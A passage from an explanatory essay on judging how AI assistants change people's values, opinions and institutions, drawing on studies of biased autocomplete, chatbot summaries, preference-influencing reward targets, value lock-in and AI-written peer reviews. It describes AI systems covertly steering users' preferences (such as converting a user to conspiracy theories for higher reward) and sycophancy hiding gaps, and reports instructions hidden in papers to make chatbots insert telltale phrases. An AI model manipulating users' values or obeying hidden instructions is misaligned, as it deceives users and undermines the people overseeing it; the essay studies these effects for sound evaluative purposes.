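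All the tests so far would miss the early stages of such a decline, because personal decisions keep improving while shared knowledge declines. An assessor can look for it by giving some of the assistant's users, with their consent, a wrong answer whose error they could discover by trying it, then recording what share notice and look for the right one. The assessor corrects the answer afterwards. If that share falls each year, people are losing the ability to correct the assistant, even if their beliefs become more accurate on every other test.

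## Judging shifts in values and politics, where there is no agreed right answer

Some questions have no answer that anyone can look up or learn by waiting. Suppose the yearly survey in the invented country also asks whether grown children should care for frail parents at home. 70% of adults said yes when the assistant arrived, and 40% say yes three years later. Many of those who changed their minds had used the assistant to arrange their parents' care, and nearly all of them say they are glad their view changed.

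When people approve of a change in their values after it has happened, their approval is weak evidence that the change was good, because whatever changed their values may also have produced the approval. Their disapproval beforehand is weak evidence that the change was bad, because people often disapprove of arrangements they have never tried. An assessor will condemn almost any change in values if they count only the earlier views, and excuse almost any if they count only the later ones.

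### Old values against new ones

The political theorist Jon Elster explained in *Sour Grapes* (1983) how approval can mislead. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when someone stops wanting a thing because it is out of reach, through a process they neither choose nor notice. He contrasts this with learning. If the available options change and then change back, an adaptive preference does too, whereas someone who has tried two ways of life and prefers one will go on preferring it.

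The people surveyed may have stopped wanting to care for their parents because their working hours made it impossible, and the assistant may have helped them feel better about it. An assessor could test this by giving a random sample of them paid leave and seeing whether they want to care for their parents again.

The women Sen describes, who report being satisfied with second-class status, may have adapted in the same way. Nussbaum can treat their satisfaction as a distortion because she has a list of what every person is owed. Without such a list, an assessor has little ground for discounting what a contented person says, but an assessor who uses one may overrule somebody who understands her own life better. Adaptation is also a reason to doubt old values, since people who insisted on care at home may have come to prefer it because their country had no decent care homes.

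The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people may be unable to judge some changes in advance, because certain experiences teach them things they could not have learned any other way and also alter what they care about. Her main real-life example is having a child, and her best-known invented one is the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but the change may have altered what they value, and you can't find out what it is like without becoming one.

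Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* sets out the resulting puzzle. Whether to take an umbrella depends on how likely rain is and how much you mind getting wet. A person deciding whether to become a parent may expect to value different things afterwards, so it is unclear which values should guide the choice. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes using all of them. His rule gives a weight to the values of past, present and future selves and picks the option with the highest total:

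total = *a* × (past rating) + *b* × (present rating) + *c* × (future rating)

Suppose a woman rates giving up care at home at −6 by her past values, −4 by her present ones and +8 by those she would have afterwards. If these ratings are weighted 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the total is +0.4, so she should give it up, but if they are weighted 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the total is −1.0, so she shouldn't. The decision depends on the weights, and no survey can supply them.

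The rule is also weaker when someone else can shape the future self. If a more persuasive assistant raised the future rating from +8 to +20, the total under the second set of weights would go from −1.0 to +2.6, and the change would count as justified because the assistant had converted her more thoroughly. Pettigrew's proposal is therefore more useful to a person planning her own life than to an assessor judging a company that may profit from the change.

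### Systems that change the preferences they serve

Developers who train an AI system to satisfy its users also have to choose between the users' old and new values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that current methods, which assume a person's preferences stay fixed, make this choice implicitly. In their model, the system's actions can change a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the person may rate the same action differently in each state.

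In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently rates seeing them at −100. If the system shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates seeing more of them at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories has the higher total score after three steps (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100).

| Whose values score the system | Behaviour that scores best | Problem |
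|---|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Converting Bob, because his later ratings outweigh the first | Bob would have objected at the start. Recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time come close to this target |
| The user's at the start | Leaving Bob alone, or always showing him conspiracies if he already believed them | The system locks in whatever the user valued first |
| The user's at the end | Soothing the worries of Alice, who had asked for help with eating healthily, until she is happy with fast food | The Alice who asked for help might be horrified |

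Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets for AI systems, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They find that every target either encourages influence people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable behaviour. Training a system to consider only the near future removes some of its incentive to change people's views but can create other incentives.

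Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For instance, Bob might dread piano lessons and then come to love them. So even a complete record of what people approved of before and after would not settle whether a change was good. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without any theory of whose values count.

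### Judging how the change came about

If approval can't settle the matter, an assessor can look at how the change happened. The researcher Nora Ammann takes this approach in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. She argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones.

In Ammann's examples, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, goes to concerts for weeks and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste can't be what is wrong with Elsa's case. For Ammann, the difference is that Daniel directed the process and could have stopped or changed course at any time. This resembles the standard of fair procedure, applied to a change within one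 person.

Her third case is the closest to using a chatbot. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after an algorithm recommends a stream of jazz videos. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never went looking for jazz either, and the algorithm mainly serves its owner's commercial interests. Ammann thinks this is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. She also accepts a drawback of her criterion, which is that it would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful.

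Using this approach, an assessor can ask whether people were given reasons, whether they could see the influence, whether they could resist or reverse it, and whether it served whoever exerted it. Each of these four tests gives the wrong answer in some ordinary cases.

People often change their values for the better without hearing an argument. Someone may stop disliking an immigrant community after living next door to a family from it, and Daniel's concerts gave him no argument for jazz. Language models, meanwhile, can produce reasons for anything. Costello and colleagues showed that a chatbot can move people towards a conspiracy theory about as easily as away from it, sometimes with carefully selected facts. So even if the assistant gave reasons for using care homes, the assessor should find out whether users came across the best reasons for care at home.

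It matters whether an influence is visible, because people can't discount one they don't know about. But few people can say where their convictions came from, and parents shape their children's values in many ways that neither notices. People can also be swayed by an influence they can see, such as advertising.

Judging a change by whether it can be reversed would count against having children and learning to read, which can't be undone. The test can also be too easy to pass. A user may be free to switch off the assistant but never want to, because her new values favour keeping it. The assessor learns more by paying some users to go without the assistant for a few months and then asking them again about their parents.

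The least reliable test is whether the influence served the influencer. Doctors earn money by persuading patients to stop smoking, and the patients benefit. A chatbot may also push a whole population in a direction that benefits nobody, because of patterns in its training text. A conflict of interest is still a reason to check more closely. If the assistant's developer also owned care homes, for example, the change in the survey would deserve an audit.

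A bad change can pass all the tests. A majority could come to support persecuting a minority after open argument and with every chance to reconsider. Persecution would fall below the floors based on rights and capabilities, so an assessor needs those floors as well.

### A writing tool with opinions

The 2026 *Science Advances* study of autocomplete is a good case for the tests because the researchers deliberately made the influence one-sided. They built a word processor whose AI suggestions favoured one side of an issue, and ran two experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments in detail.

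In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others saw GPT-3.5 suggestions that favoured the tests, each about 24 words long, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. On a five-point scale, the people who had suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote without help. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

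The comparison with the list helps with the test of reasons. If arguments alone had moved people, reading them in a list should have worked about as well as the suggestions did, unless people read the list less carefully. Around 30% of the people with suggestions accepted none, and the shift appeared among them too. But they chose to accept none and weren't assigned to, so comparing them with the people who wrote without help is less reliable than comparing the full groups.

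In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, this time with GPT-4. The opinions of people who saw biased suggestions moved towards the position those suggestions favoured, while opinions in the control group did not move. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote and telling others about it afterwards did not reduce the shift.

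The influence clearly fails the test of visibility. Most participants denied that the tool had affected their thinking, and roughly three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Warnings also failed, which suggests that people could not easily resist the influence even when they knew about it. Whether it wears off is unknown, because the researchers measured only short-term effects. They also don't know how it works. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from what they had written, or had one side's arguments fresh in mind.

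Commercial writing tools are not usually built to argue for one side. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that deliberate bias is now "a very plausible scenario". The study is good evidence of what a company or government could do with such a tool, but weaker evidence of what existing tools do by default.

Analysts who tracked only the spread of answers in the invented country's survey would miss a uniform shift of half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, which is equivalent to 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If an assistant moved every adult 12 points in the same direction, the standard deviation would stay at 24.

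### Accurate summaries that move opinion

The study described in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) is harder to judge because nobody told the default chatbot to persuade and its texts were factually accurate. The 1,912 participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that demanded more representation of ethnic minorities in academia. Some read the Wikipedia entries, some read summaries that GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request, and others read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing.

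Afterwards, participants answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the default summaries, according to *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026). The researchers describe this as a slight move from a moderate to a somewhat liberal stance. The 0.1-point difference is only 2.5% of the scale's range, and the change of label may reflect little more than the averages falling on either side of 3.5.

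The researchers chose obscure events because people have firmer opinions about famous ones. Daniel Karell, the senior author, thinks they would probably have found no effect if they had used the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The researchers attribute the difference to a latent liberal bias in GPT-4o, but the same numbers could arise if the Wikipedia entries used for comparison leaned slightly conservative. It also isn't obvious that the more liberal readers were misled. Someone who learns why workers went on strike may have good reason to become more sympathetic to strikes. The test of reasons is inconclusive here because the readers got true information but did not choose its emphasis.

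The default summaries are less transparent than Wikipedia, whose readers can inspect how editors changed an entry. Karell's main worry is that AI companies can shape opinion through systems whose development outsiders can't see, and that worry would remain even if the measured effect were zero.

The liberal version of the framed summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives, but the conservative version had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives. A chatbot with a liberal slant would move the whole population in one direction, while one with a conservative slant might widen the spread of opinion by moving conservatives further from everyone else.

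### Essays that lose their positions

Writing with AI can change the opinions people express, whether or not it changes what they believe. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 randomly given access to GPT-4o mini, 28 used it little or not at all to generate text, and 27 used it extensively. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question.

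The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the model, so the 70% may not be an effect of the model. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let the model do the writing. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would remove this problem, though the light users would dilute any effect.

A second analysis gives better evidence of cause. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and then revised after feedback from experts. They gave the original drafts and the feedback to three language models. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions, while the models' revisions were larger and shifted the essays in a common direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. For example, one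 student concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. After a model's grammar edit, the essay said that America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently and "truly reap their advantages".

These results describe texts, and the writers' opinions may not have changed. Heavy users were significantly more likely to say that the essay was less creative and not in their own voice. But an assessor who judged opinion from published essays would conclude that people had become more moderate, when only their writing may have changed.

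The same caution applies to the researchers' finding about peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers. An earlier analysis classified 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference in 2026 as AI-generated. Those reviews scored papers one point higher on average and gave less weight to clarity and significance. Reviewers who delegate their work to AI might have been more lenient anyway.

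If AI narrows the range of arguments people see, that could matter more for their values than whether its tone is neutral, because people who are deciding what to value need to know the alternatives. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five companies' models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In 61 longer debates from the *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

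One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility, as did two of the nine human writers. Other human writers discussed religious purification, differences between cultures and the futility of trying to control suburban life. On yes-or-no questions, the models also took strong positions less often, in 63.4% of their essays compared with 76.1% of the human ones.

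The gap probably overstates what ordinary people would lose. The publications invited their contributors, and editors are likely to look for people who disagree. The researchers also kept only one representative argument from each model per debate, which may have left out rarer arguments.

When Kim and colleagues asked for varied essays, a typical model covered about half of the distinct human arguments, and the five models together covered 73.9%. The models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made. A user who wants opposing arguments can therefore get many of them by asking. The study doesn't measure how many users ask, or whether reading the narrower set of arguments changes people's opinions. An assessor would need to know both to apply the test of reasons.

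### Whether small effects add up

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that fears about AI's effect on public opinion are probably overstated. Most people will still consume little political news, and it is hard to change many people's opinions for long, so AI is more likely to reinforce existing habits than to transform them. The preprint argues that larger effects are likely elsewhere, because AI makes it easier for organisations with few resources to produce content and monitor people, and governments that control its development may build their preferred narratives into it.

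The experiments are compatible with this view. The Yale effect was small even though the researchers deliberately chose subjects that few people know, and the autocomplete study didn't measure whether its larger effect lasted. Naaman replies that small shifts can matter when they all go in the same direction. He told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election.

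Repeated use could also enlarge a small effect, depending on how quickly each shift fades. Suppose a user reads one slanted summary a week, each moves her by 0.1 points, and a share *r* of her accumulated shift survives to the following week. Her total shift then approaches 0.1/(1 − *r*), which is 0.2 points if half of it fades each week and a full point, or a quarter of the scale, if a tenth fades. Neither study measured how quickly the shifts faded. The drop in conspiracy beliefs that Costello and colleagues measured had not faded after two months, but it came from long conversations about a theory that mattered to the participant.

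The argument from low interest in politics also covers only part of the problem. A person who never reads political news may still ask an assistant how to look after her mother, what to teach her children or whether to leave a job. If the answers have a common slant, her values could change even if she remains uninterested in politics. The experiments described here provide little evidence about this kind of influence.

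### A model of assistants that hold values in place

An assistant could also do harm by keeping people's values as they are. Three Google DeepMind researchers, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values. Three quantities describe each person:

- *V*, the values the user holds now.
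- *M*, the assistant's model of those values.
- *E*, the set of values that would serve the user best in present conditions, which the researchers call the environmental optimum.

At each step, the assistant updates its model by moving a fraction *λ* of the way towards the user's current values:

new *M* = *M* + *λ*(*V* − *M*)

The user's values also change:

new *V* = *V* + *w*(*E* − *V*) + *α*(*M* − *V*) + a pull towards friends' values + random variation

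The *w* term represents learning from experience, which draws the user towards the optimum. The *α* term represents the assistant's influence, which Tomašev and colleagues call alignment strength. In the basic model, the assistant has no opinions of its own, but its picture of the user is always slightly out of date, so it pulls her back towards who she used to be.

If the optimum moves at a constant speed *v*, a single user ends up trailing behind it by a fixed distance:

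lag = *v* × (*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*)

The table uses the researchers' default values (*λ* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and a speed of 0.002 per step) to show how alignment strength affects one user, leaving out friends and random variation. The last column applies the same equations to an optimum that jumps once and then stays still.

| Alignment strength (*α*) | Lag behind a steadily moving optimum | Steps needed to close half the gap after one jump |
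|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | 0.04 | About 14 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.08 | About 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | About 80 |

Tomašev and colleagues call this effect value lock-in. In one simulation with a very large jump, users with an alignment strength of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with 0.5 were still far behind when the simulation ended 120 steps later. The single-user equations imply that the second group would eventually catch up if nothing else changed, so lock-in in this model is a long delay that becomes permanent only if conditions keep changing.

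Users would have trouble noticing the problem. Under steady change, the distance between a user's values and the assistant's model of them is *v*/*λ*, or 0.02, whatever the alignment strength. A strongly aligned assistant therefore seems to understand its user exactly as well as a weakly aligned one, even though it leaves her three times as far behind. The researchers call this a trust trap and add that sycophancy would make it worse by hiding the gap.

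The model also produces convergence, but in its basic form the assistants don't cause it. Suppose one community does best with values at +1 and another at −1. If friends in both communities strongly influence each other, everyone ends up near 0, which suits nobody. Once conditions are stable, each assistant has caught up with its user and stops influencing them, so alignment strength has no effect on where people end up. Tomašev and colleagues find a direct effect when a developer builds one fixed set of values into every assistant. In another version of the model, the optimum itself moves towards the population's average values, so assistants that slow changes in their users' values also slow changes in institutions.

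All the model's conclusions depend on *E*. Tomašev and colleagues call the distance between *V* and *E* the maladaptation gap, and they define utility so that it falls as the gap grows. A user who lags behind *E* is therefore worse off by definition. To apply the model to the survey about care for parents, someone would first have to decide whether *E* had moved towards care homes, which is what people disagree about.

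Suppose a government begins to persecute a minority, and people who join in get better jobs and keep their friends. If *E* represents the values that bring success in those conditions, it moves towards intolerance. Users with strongly aligned assistants stay tolerant for longer, so the model scores them as maladapted. The researchers acknowledge that the model "does not distinguish between adaptive and harmful drift" and that strong alignment to historical values might protect people in some catastrophes.

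Their remedy has the same difficulty. They suggest an assistant should reduce its influence when its user's values are far from the optimum, and restore it when she has caught up. To do this, the assistant would have to know the optimum. Tomašev and colleagues say that a real system would need substitute signals, and whoever chose those signals would be choosing the direction in which people's values should change.

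The model predicts that after a war, a pandemic or another upheaval, people with highly personalised assistants will change their values more slowly than similar people without them. An assessor can check this without deciding which values are best. If surveys confirmed it, the assessor could ask whether users knew that the assistant was slowing the change in their values, and whether they could have told it to stop.

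## Telling the erosion of an institution from its reform

Institutions are easier to judge than values in one respect, because most have a stated purpose. People may never agree on whether grown children should care for frail parents, but few dispute that a benefits office exists to pay people what the law entitles them to. But an institution can get worse at serving its purpose while its rules stay the same and its published statistics improve.

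### Four kinds of gradual change

Institutions often change in steps too small to attract attention. Mahoney and Thelen give the British House of Lords as an example in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. It grew out of informal consultations between the Crown and powerful landowners in the thirteenth century, and by the early nineteenth century it was a hereditary chamber at the centre of British politics. It still exists, but it has much less power and most of its members are appointed.

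Thelen and the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck had earlier sorted such changes into types. An imaginary benefits office can illustrate the four types that researchers use most. Its caseworkers read and decide each claim, and anyone they refuse can appeal to a panel of three officials.

- **Displacement** means that one arrangement takes over from another. According to the summary in *Characterising institutional change* (2011), the newcomer has often existed for years in a minor role, as free-market arrangements had before the 1980s. The office might let software decide the simplest renewals, then move one type of claim after another to it until caseworkers decide almost nothing.
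- **Layering** means that people attach something new to an existing institution, and the addition gradually changes how the whole works. The office might add an AI recommendation to every file. Caseworkers still decide, but they now start from the recommendation.
- **Drift** means that the rules stay the same while circumstances change, so the rules have a different effect. Claimants might start writing appeals with chatbots. If appeals rise tenfold and the panel still has three members, a reply that took a month may take most of a year.
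- **Conversion** means that people put existing rules to a new use. The office might have a rule that an officer must review every decision, which its drafters wrote to make somebody read the file. Managers could start counting a click on an approval screen as a review.

Streeck and Thelen use "drift" only for gradual change in which nobody adapts the rules to new circumstances.

An auditor who compared the office's old and new rule books would find no sign of the drift or the conversion, and perhaps one added line for the layering, so the auditor has to look at what people do. Suppose caseworkers used to overrule a junior colleague's draft in 12 of every 100 files and now overrule the AI in 1 of 100. Either the AI's drafts are better or nobody is reading the files. To find out, the auditor could put 20 deliberately wrong recommendations into test files. Catching 18 of them would show that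 caseworkers are reviewing the files, while catching only 3 would show that the review is a formality.

Mahoney and Thelen argue that the kind of change depends on whether opponents can block a formal change and how much leeway people have in applying the rules. They expect layering (with little leeway) or drift (with a lot) where opponents can block a change, and displacement (with little leeway) or conversion (with a lot) where opponents can't. If they are right, a law that forbids an office to replace its caseworkers may lead to less visible changes, because managers can still change what the caseworkers do.

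None of the four is good or bad in itself. Judges who apply an old privacy law to mobile phones are converting it, and many people would call that an improvement.

### Five checks

To judge a particular change, an assessor can go through five checks, in this order.

| Check | Points to reform | Points to erosion |
|---|---|---|
| What are the institution's purposes? | The change serves them, or people with the authority to do so have openly revised them | The list has shrunk to what the new system does well |
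| How well does it now perform on each? | Some purposes gain and none loses much | Only the purposes that are easy to count gain |
| Who can challenge a decision? | People learn the reasons, and reviewers correct a larger share of errors | People can't find out the reasons, or reviewers rarely overrule the system |
| Who authorized the change? | A body that answers to the people affected decided in public | A supplier or individual staff decided, or nobody did |
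| Can the institution undo it? | Staff, records and money for the old method remain | Skilled staff have left, or only the supplier holds the records |

The assessor should list the institution's purposes as they stood before the change, because people tend to redescribe an institution to fit what it has become. The list should draw on the founding law, on staff and on the people the institution serves. But purposes can change for good reasons, and an institution judged by its original purpose can then look like a failure. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2026) mentions the March of Dimes, an American charity that set out to cure polio and, after the vaccine succeeded, turned to preventing birth defects and infant deaths.

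The assessor should choose a baseline for the institution's performance before seeing the results. Some purposes need unusual measures. For example, if a benefits office is meant to give people reasons they can understand, the assessor can ask a sample of refused claimants why the office refused them and compare their answers with the reasons in their files.

The most important check is whether people can challenge decisions, because the ability to correct errors limits the damage from other failures. Individuals can't easily see for themselves when they have lost this ability. In an example from Hartzog and Silbey, an insurer uses an AI filter to decide which medical bills to cover, and the patient learns only that her costs have risen. She can't tell whether there was a good reason for the increase, so she has no basis for disputing it.

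Authorization is weaker evidence that a change is reform rather than erosion. A parliament can vote openly to abolish a useful right of appeal, and nurses can improve a ward by adopting a checklist that no manager approved. Authorization mainly shows who should answer for the change and whether it meets the standard of fair procedure.

Some good reforms are also hard to undo, such as closing a corrupt agency. So if a change would be hard to undo, that is a reason to demand better evidence before making it, but it doesn't show that the change is bad. An office that uses an AI system can work without it for one week a year to test whether it could still go back.

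The checks can conflict. If an office becomes faster but also harder to challenge, the assessor should report both results, since a single label would hide one of them.

### The benefits office in numbers

Suppose the office decides 1,000 claims a year. Independent caseworkers re-examine all the claims from two years, one before the office adopted an AI system and one after.

| Out of 1,000 decisions | Before | After |
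|---|---|---|
| Wrong first decisions | 80 | 50 |
| Errors corrected on appeal | 40 | 5 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 40 | 45 |
| Share of errors corrected | 50% | 10% |

The office can truthfully announce that its first decisions are now 95% accurate, up from 92%. But once appeals are over, 95.5% of claimants have the right decision, down from 96%. To match the old 96%, the office would have had to correct at least 10 of the 50 errors.

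The rise from 40 uncorrected errors to 45 could easily be chance, even if the underlying rate had not changed. In an office with 100,000 decisions a year and the same rates, the rise would be from 4,000 to 4,500, which would hardly ever happen by chance. The fall in the share of errors corrected, from half to a tenth, is too large to be chance even in the small office. So the small office has good evidence that its appeals stopped working, but little evidence about whether its final decisions got worse.

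The table also doesn't show who was harmed. People appeal when the office wrongly refuses them and almost never when it wrongly pays them. Suppose the 80 old errors were 50 wrongful refusals and 30 wrongful payments. Appeals corrected 40 of the refusals, so 10 people went without money they were owed. The same figures for the new system are compatible with two very different situations:

- If its 50 errors are 45 refusals and 5 payments, and appeals correct 5 refusals, then 40 people go without.
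- If its 50 errors are 6 refusals and 44 payments, and appeals correct 5 refusals, then only 1 person goes without. Appeals fell because there was little left to appeal against, though the public now pays for 44 mistakes.

Paying people what they are owed and protecting public money are different purposes, so an assessor who had listed the office's purposes would have separated the two kinds of error from the start. The assessor should also wait until the time for appeals has passed for both years' decisions. Otherwise the newer decisions will seem to have fewer corrections only because some appeals are still open.

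If the first situation is the real one, the next question is why people stopped appealing successfully. The refusal letters may no longer give reasons, or the panel may see the AI's recommendation and defer to it. The office could fix either problem and keep the system. If appeals again corrected half of the errors, 25 would remain, fewer than in the old office.

Finally, suppose the director bought the system under a general power to buy software, the legislature never discussed it, and 30 of the 40 caseworkers have since left. The change then fails the last three checks. First decisions have improved, but the office has lost much of its ability to find and correct its own mistakes.

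### AI-written peer reviews

Peer review is an institution that AI has changed while its forms stayed the same. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that 21% of the about 75,000 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) were AI-generated.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared the AI-written reviews with human ones, using about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers. For each paper, Pangram's software had classified one review as entirely human and the other as entirely AI-written. Because both reviews concern the same paper, the differences can't be due to AI users having received better papers.

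According to the abstract, the scores differ by a full point, but in the results AI-written reviews average 4.43 and human ones 4.13, a gap of 0.3 points, or about 7%. If one of a paper's four reviews is AI-written, the paper's average score rises by less than 0.1 points, which would matter only for papers close to the cutoff.

The change in criteria is larger. Human reviewers were 58% more likely than AI-written reviews to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84% more likely to comment on scalability (whether a method still works on larger problems).

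On the harmful reading, a scientific field began to judge work by different standards. This resembles conversion, except that nobody redirected the rules on purpose. Authors will learn what gets a good review, so the new standards could affect even papers written without AI.

On the benign reading, the old standards were not very reliable and the new ones may be as good. In 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, another major AI conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 23% of them. Many scientists also want reviewers to check reproducibility more often.

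To choose between these readings, an assessor would need to know which papers deserved to be accepted. The assessor could check in five years whether human or AI scores better predicted which results other researchers replicated. The measured differences are also uncertain, because they depend on software that may misclassify some reviews. If it tends to label formulaic human reviews as AI-written, some of the apparent gap between AI and human reviewers is a gap between formulaic and careful human reviews.

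The evidence on accountability is clearer. Abdulhai and colleagues write that ICLR prohibits reviewers from generating reviews with AI, but its published policy for 2026 required reviewers to disclose AI use and held them responsible for what they posted. On either account, a reviewer who secretly submitted a chatbot's review broke the rules. Authors can reply to their reviewers, but a reviewer who didn't form the judgement in a review can't explain or reconsider it.

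The organizers had already tried an authorized alternative. In a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, an AI system privately sent some reviewers suggestions for improving their drafts, and 27% of those reviewers revised their reviews. Reviewers still wrote their own reviews and were responsible for them, so this kind of layering keeps accountability in place, at least while reviewers continue to read the papers.

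After Pangram published its figures in November 2025, ICLR's organizers warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews containing false claims could have their own papers rejected. ICML 2026 had two policies for reviewers, one banning AI and the other allowing limited use. In March 2026 its organizers rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by reviewers who had agreed to the ban but used AI anyway. The organizers caught these reviewers by hiding instructions in the papers under review that led chatbots to insert telltale phrases. This method misses anyone who removes the phrases, but the rejections show that organizers could still enforce a rule, so the change was not yet beyond their control.

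### Science done with AI tools

A much larger study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), is about what scientists choose to work on. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI methods. It found 310,957 (0.75%) and agreed well with expert judges.

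Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. Junior scientists who used it became research leaders after 7.33 years on average, compared with 8.70 for the others. More able or better-funded scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI. The advantage remained among people with similar early careers, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

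To measure the range of topics, they had a language model turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a batch of papers with points *pᵢ* and centre *c*, the "knowledge extent" is the distance from the centre to the furthest paper:

extent = max ‖*pᵢ* − *c*‖

The median extent of AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of other papers, and the same pattern appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Extent depends on the furthest paper, so a few outliers could explain the difference, but AI papers were also less evenly spread across topics.

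According to the abstract, AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63%. But that figure comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. If a library with 1,000 varied books buys ten cookbooks, the cookbooks cover fewer subjects than the rest, but the library hasn't lost anything. It loses range only if it buys cookbooks in place of other books. Similarly, AI narrows science only if it draws scientists away from topics they would otherwise have studied.

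On the harmful reading, that is happening. The rewards for using AI are large, and Hao and colleagues found that it is used most where data are plentiful. Questions with little data, such as the origins of natural phenomena, could be neglected. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. The researchers describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics, where people may unknowingly duplicate each other's work.

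The researchers also offer a benign reading, that overlapping work can help scientists replicate and extend results and turn them into practical solutions sooner. They also found that the papers citing a given AI paper cover a range of topics 3.46% wider than those citing a non-AI paper. This supports the benign reading because it suggests that individual AI papers don't lead to narrower follow-up work.

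Each reading stresses a different purpose of science. AI tools may help scientists solve known problems more than they help them find new ones. The change would then be a reform by the first purpose and an erosion by the second. An assessor could test whether AI is displacing other research by counting the papers published each year on questions with little data. If the number falls as scientists take up AI, and falls more than in fields that adopted AI late, that supports the harmful reading. If it holds steady, AI has added a narrow body of work without shrinking the range of research.

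Research also has to train new scientists, and the evidence on how AI affects this is mixed. Teams that used AI had 1.99 junior scientists on average, against 2.89 in other teams, while the number of established scientists differed much less, at 3.58 against 4.01. Junior scientists who used AI were more likely to become leaders, though that difference was statistically weak in several fields. If there are fewer junior places overall, it may be harder to return to older methods later.

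Most of this evidence predates chatbots. The most common methods in the AI papers included support vector machines and principal component analysis, decades-old techniques for sorting and summarising data. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in the first years of generative AI, but call that analysis preliminary.

### Does AI destroy institutions?

Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, would regard case-by-case checks as too optimistic. They argue that AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions" because the way they work undermines expertise, cuts decision-making short, and isolates people from one another.

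They argue that AI harms expertise whether it is right or wrong. When a system is right, staff practise less and stop passing on what they know, and when it is wrong, somebody has to find and repair the errors. On decisions, they argue that software hides rules people could otherwise question and never refuses an order. They contrast it with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 did not report an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a false alarm. On isolation, they cite a study in which about half the people who received careless AI-generated work from colleagues came to see the sender as less creative and less capable.

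The dilemma proves less than they claim, because skills can fade slowly and errors can be easy to correct. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on the case. The benefits office would do better with the AI system and working appeals than with neither. But the dilemma does expose a weakness in relying on appeals. The people who hear them learned to spot errors by deciding claims themselves, and in ten years there may be nobody left who has done so. An office can test for this loss of skill by planting errors in cases and comparing how many its newer and longer-serving appeal officers find.

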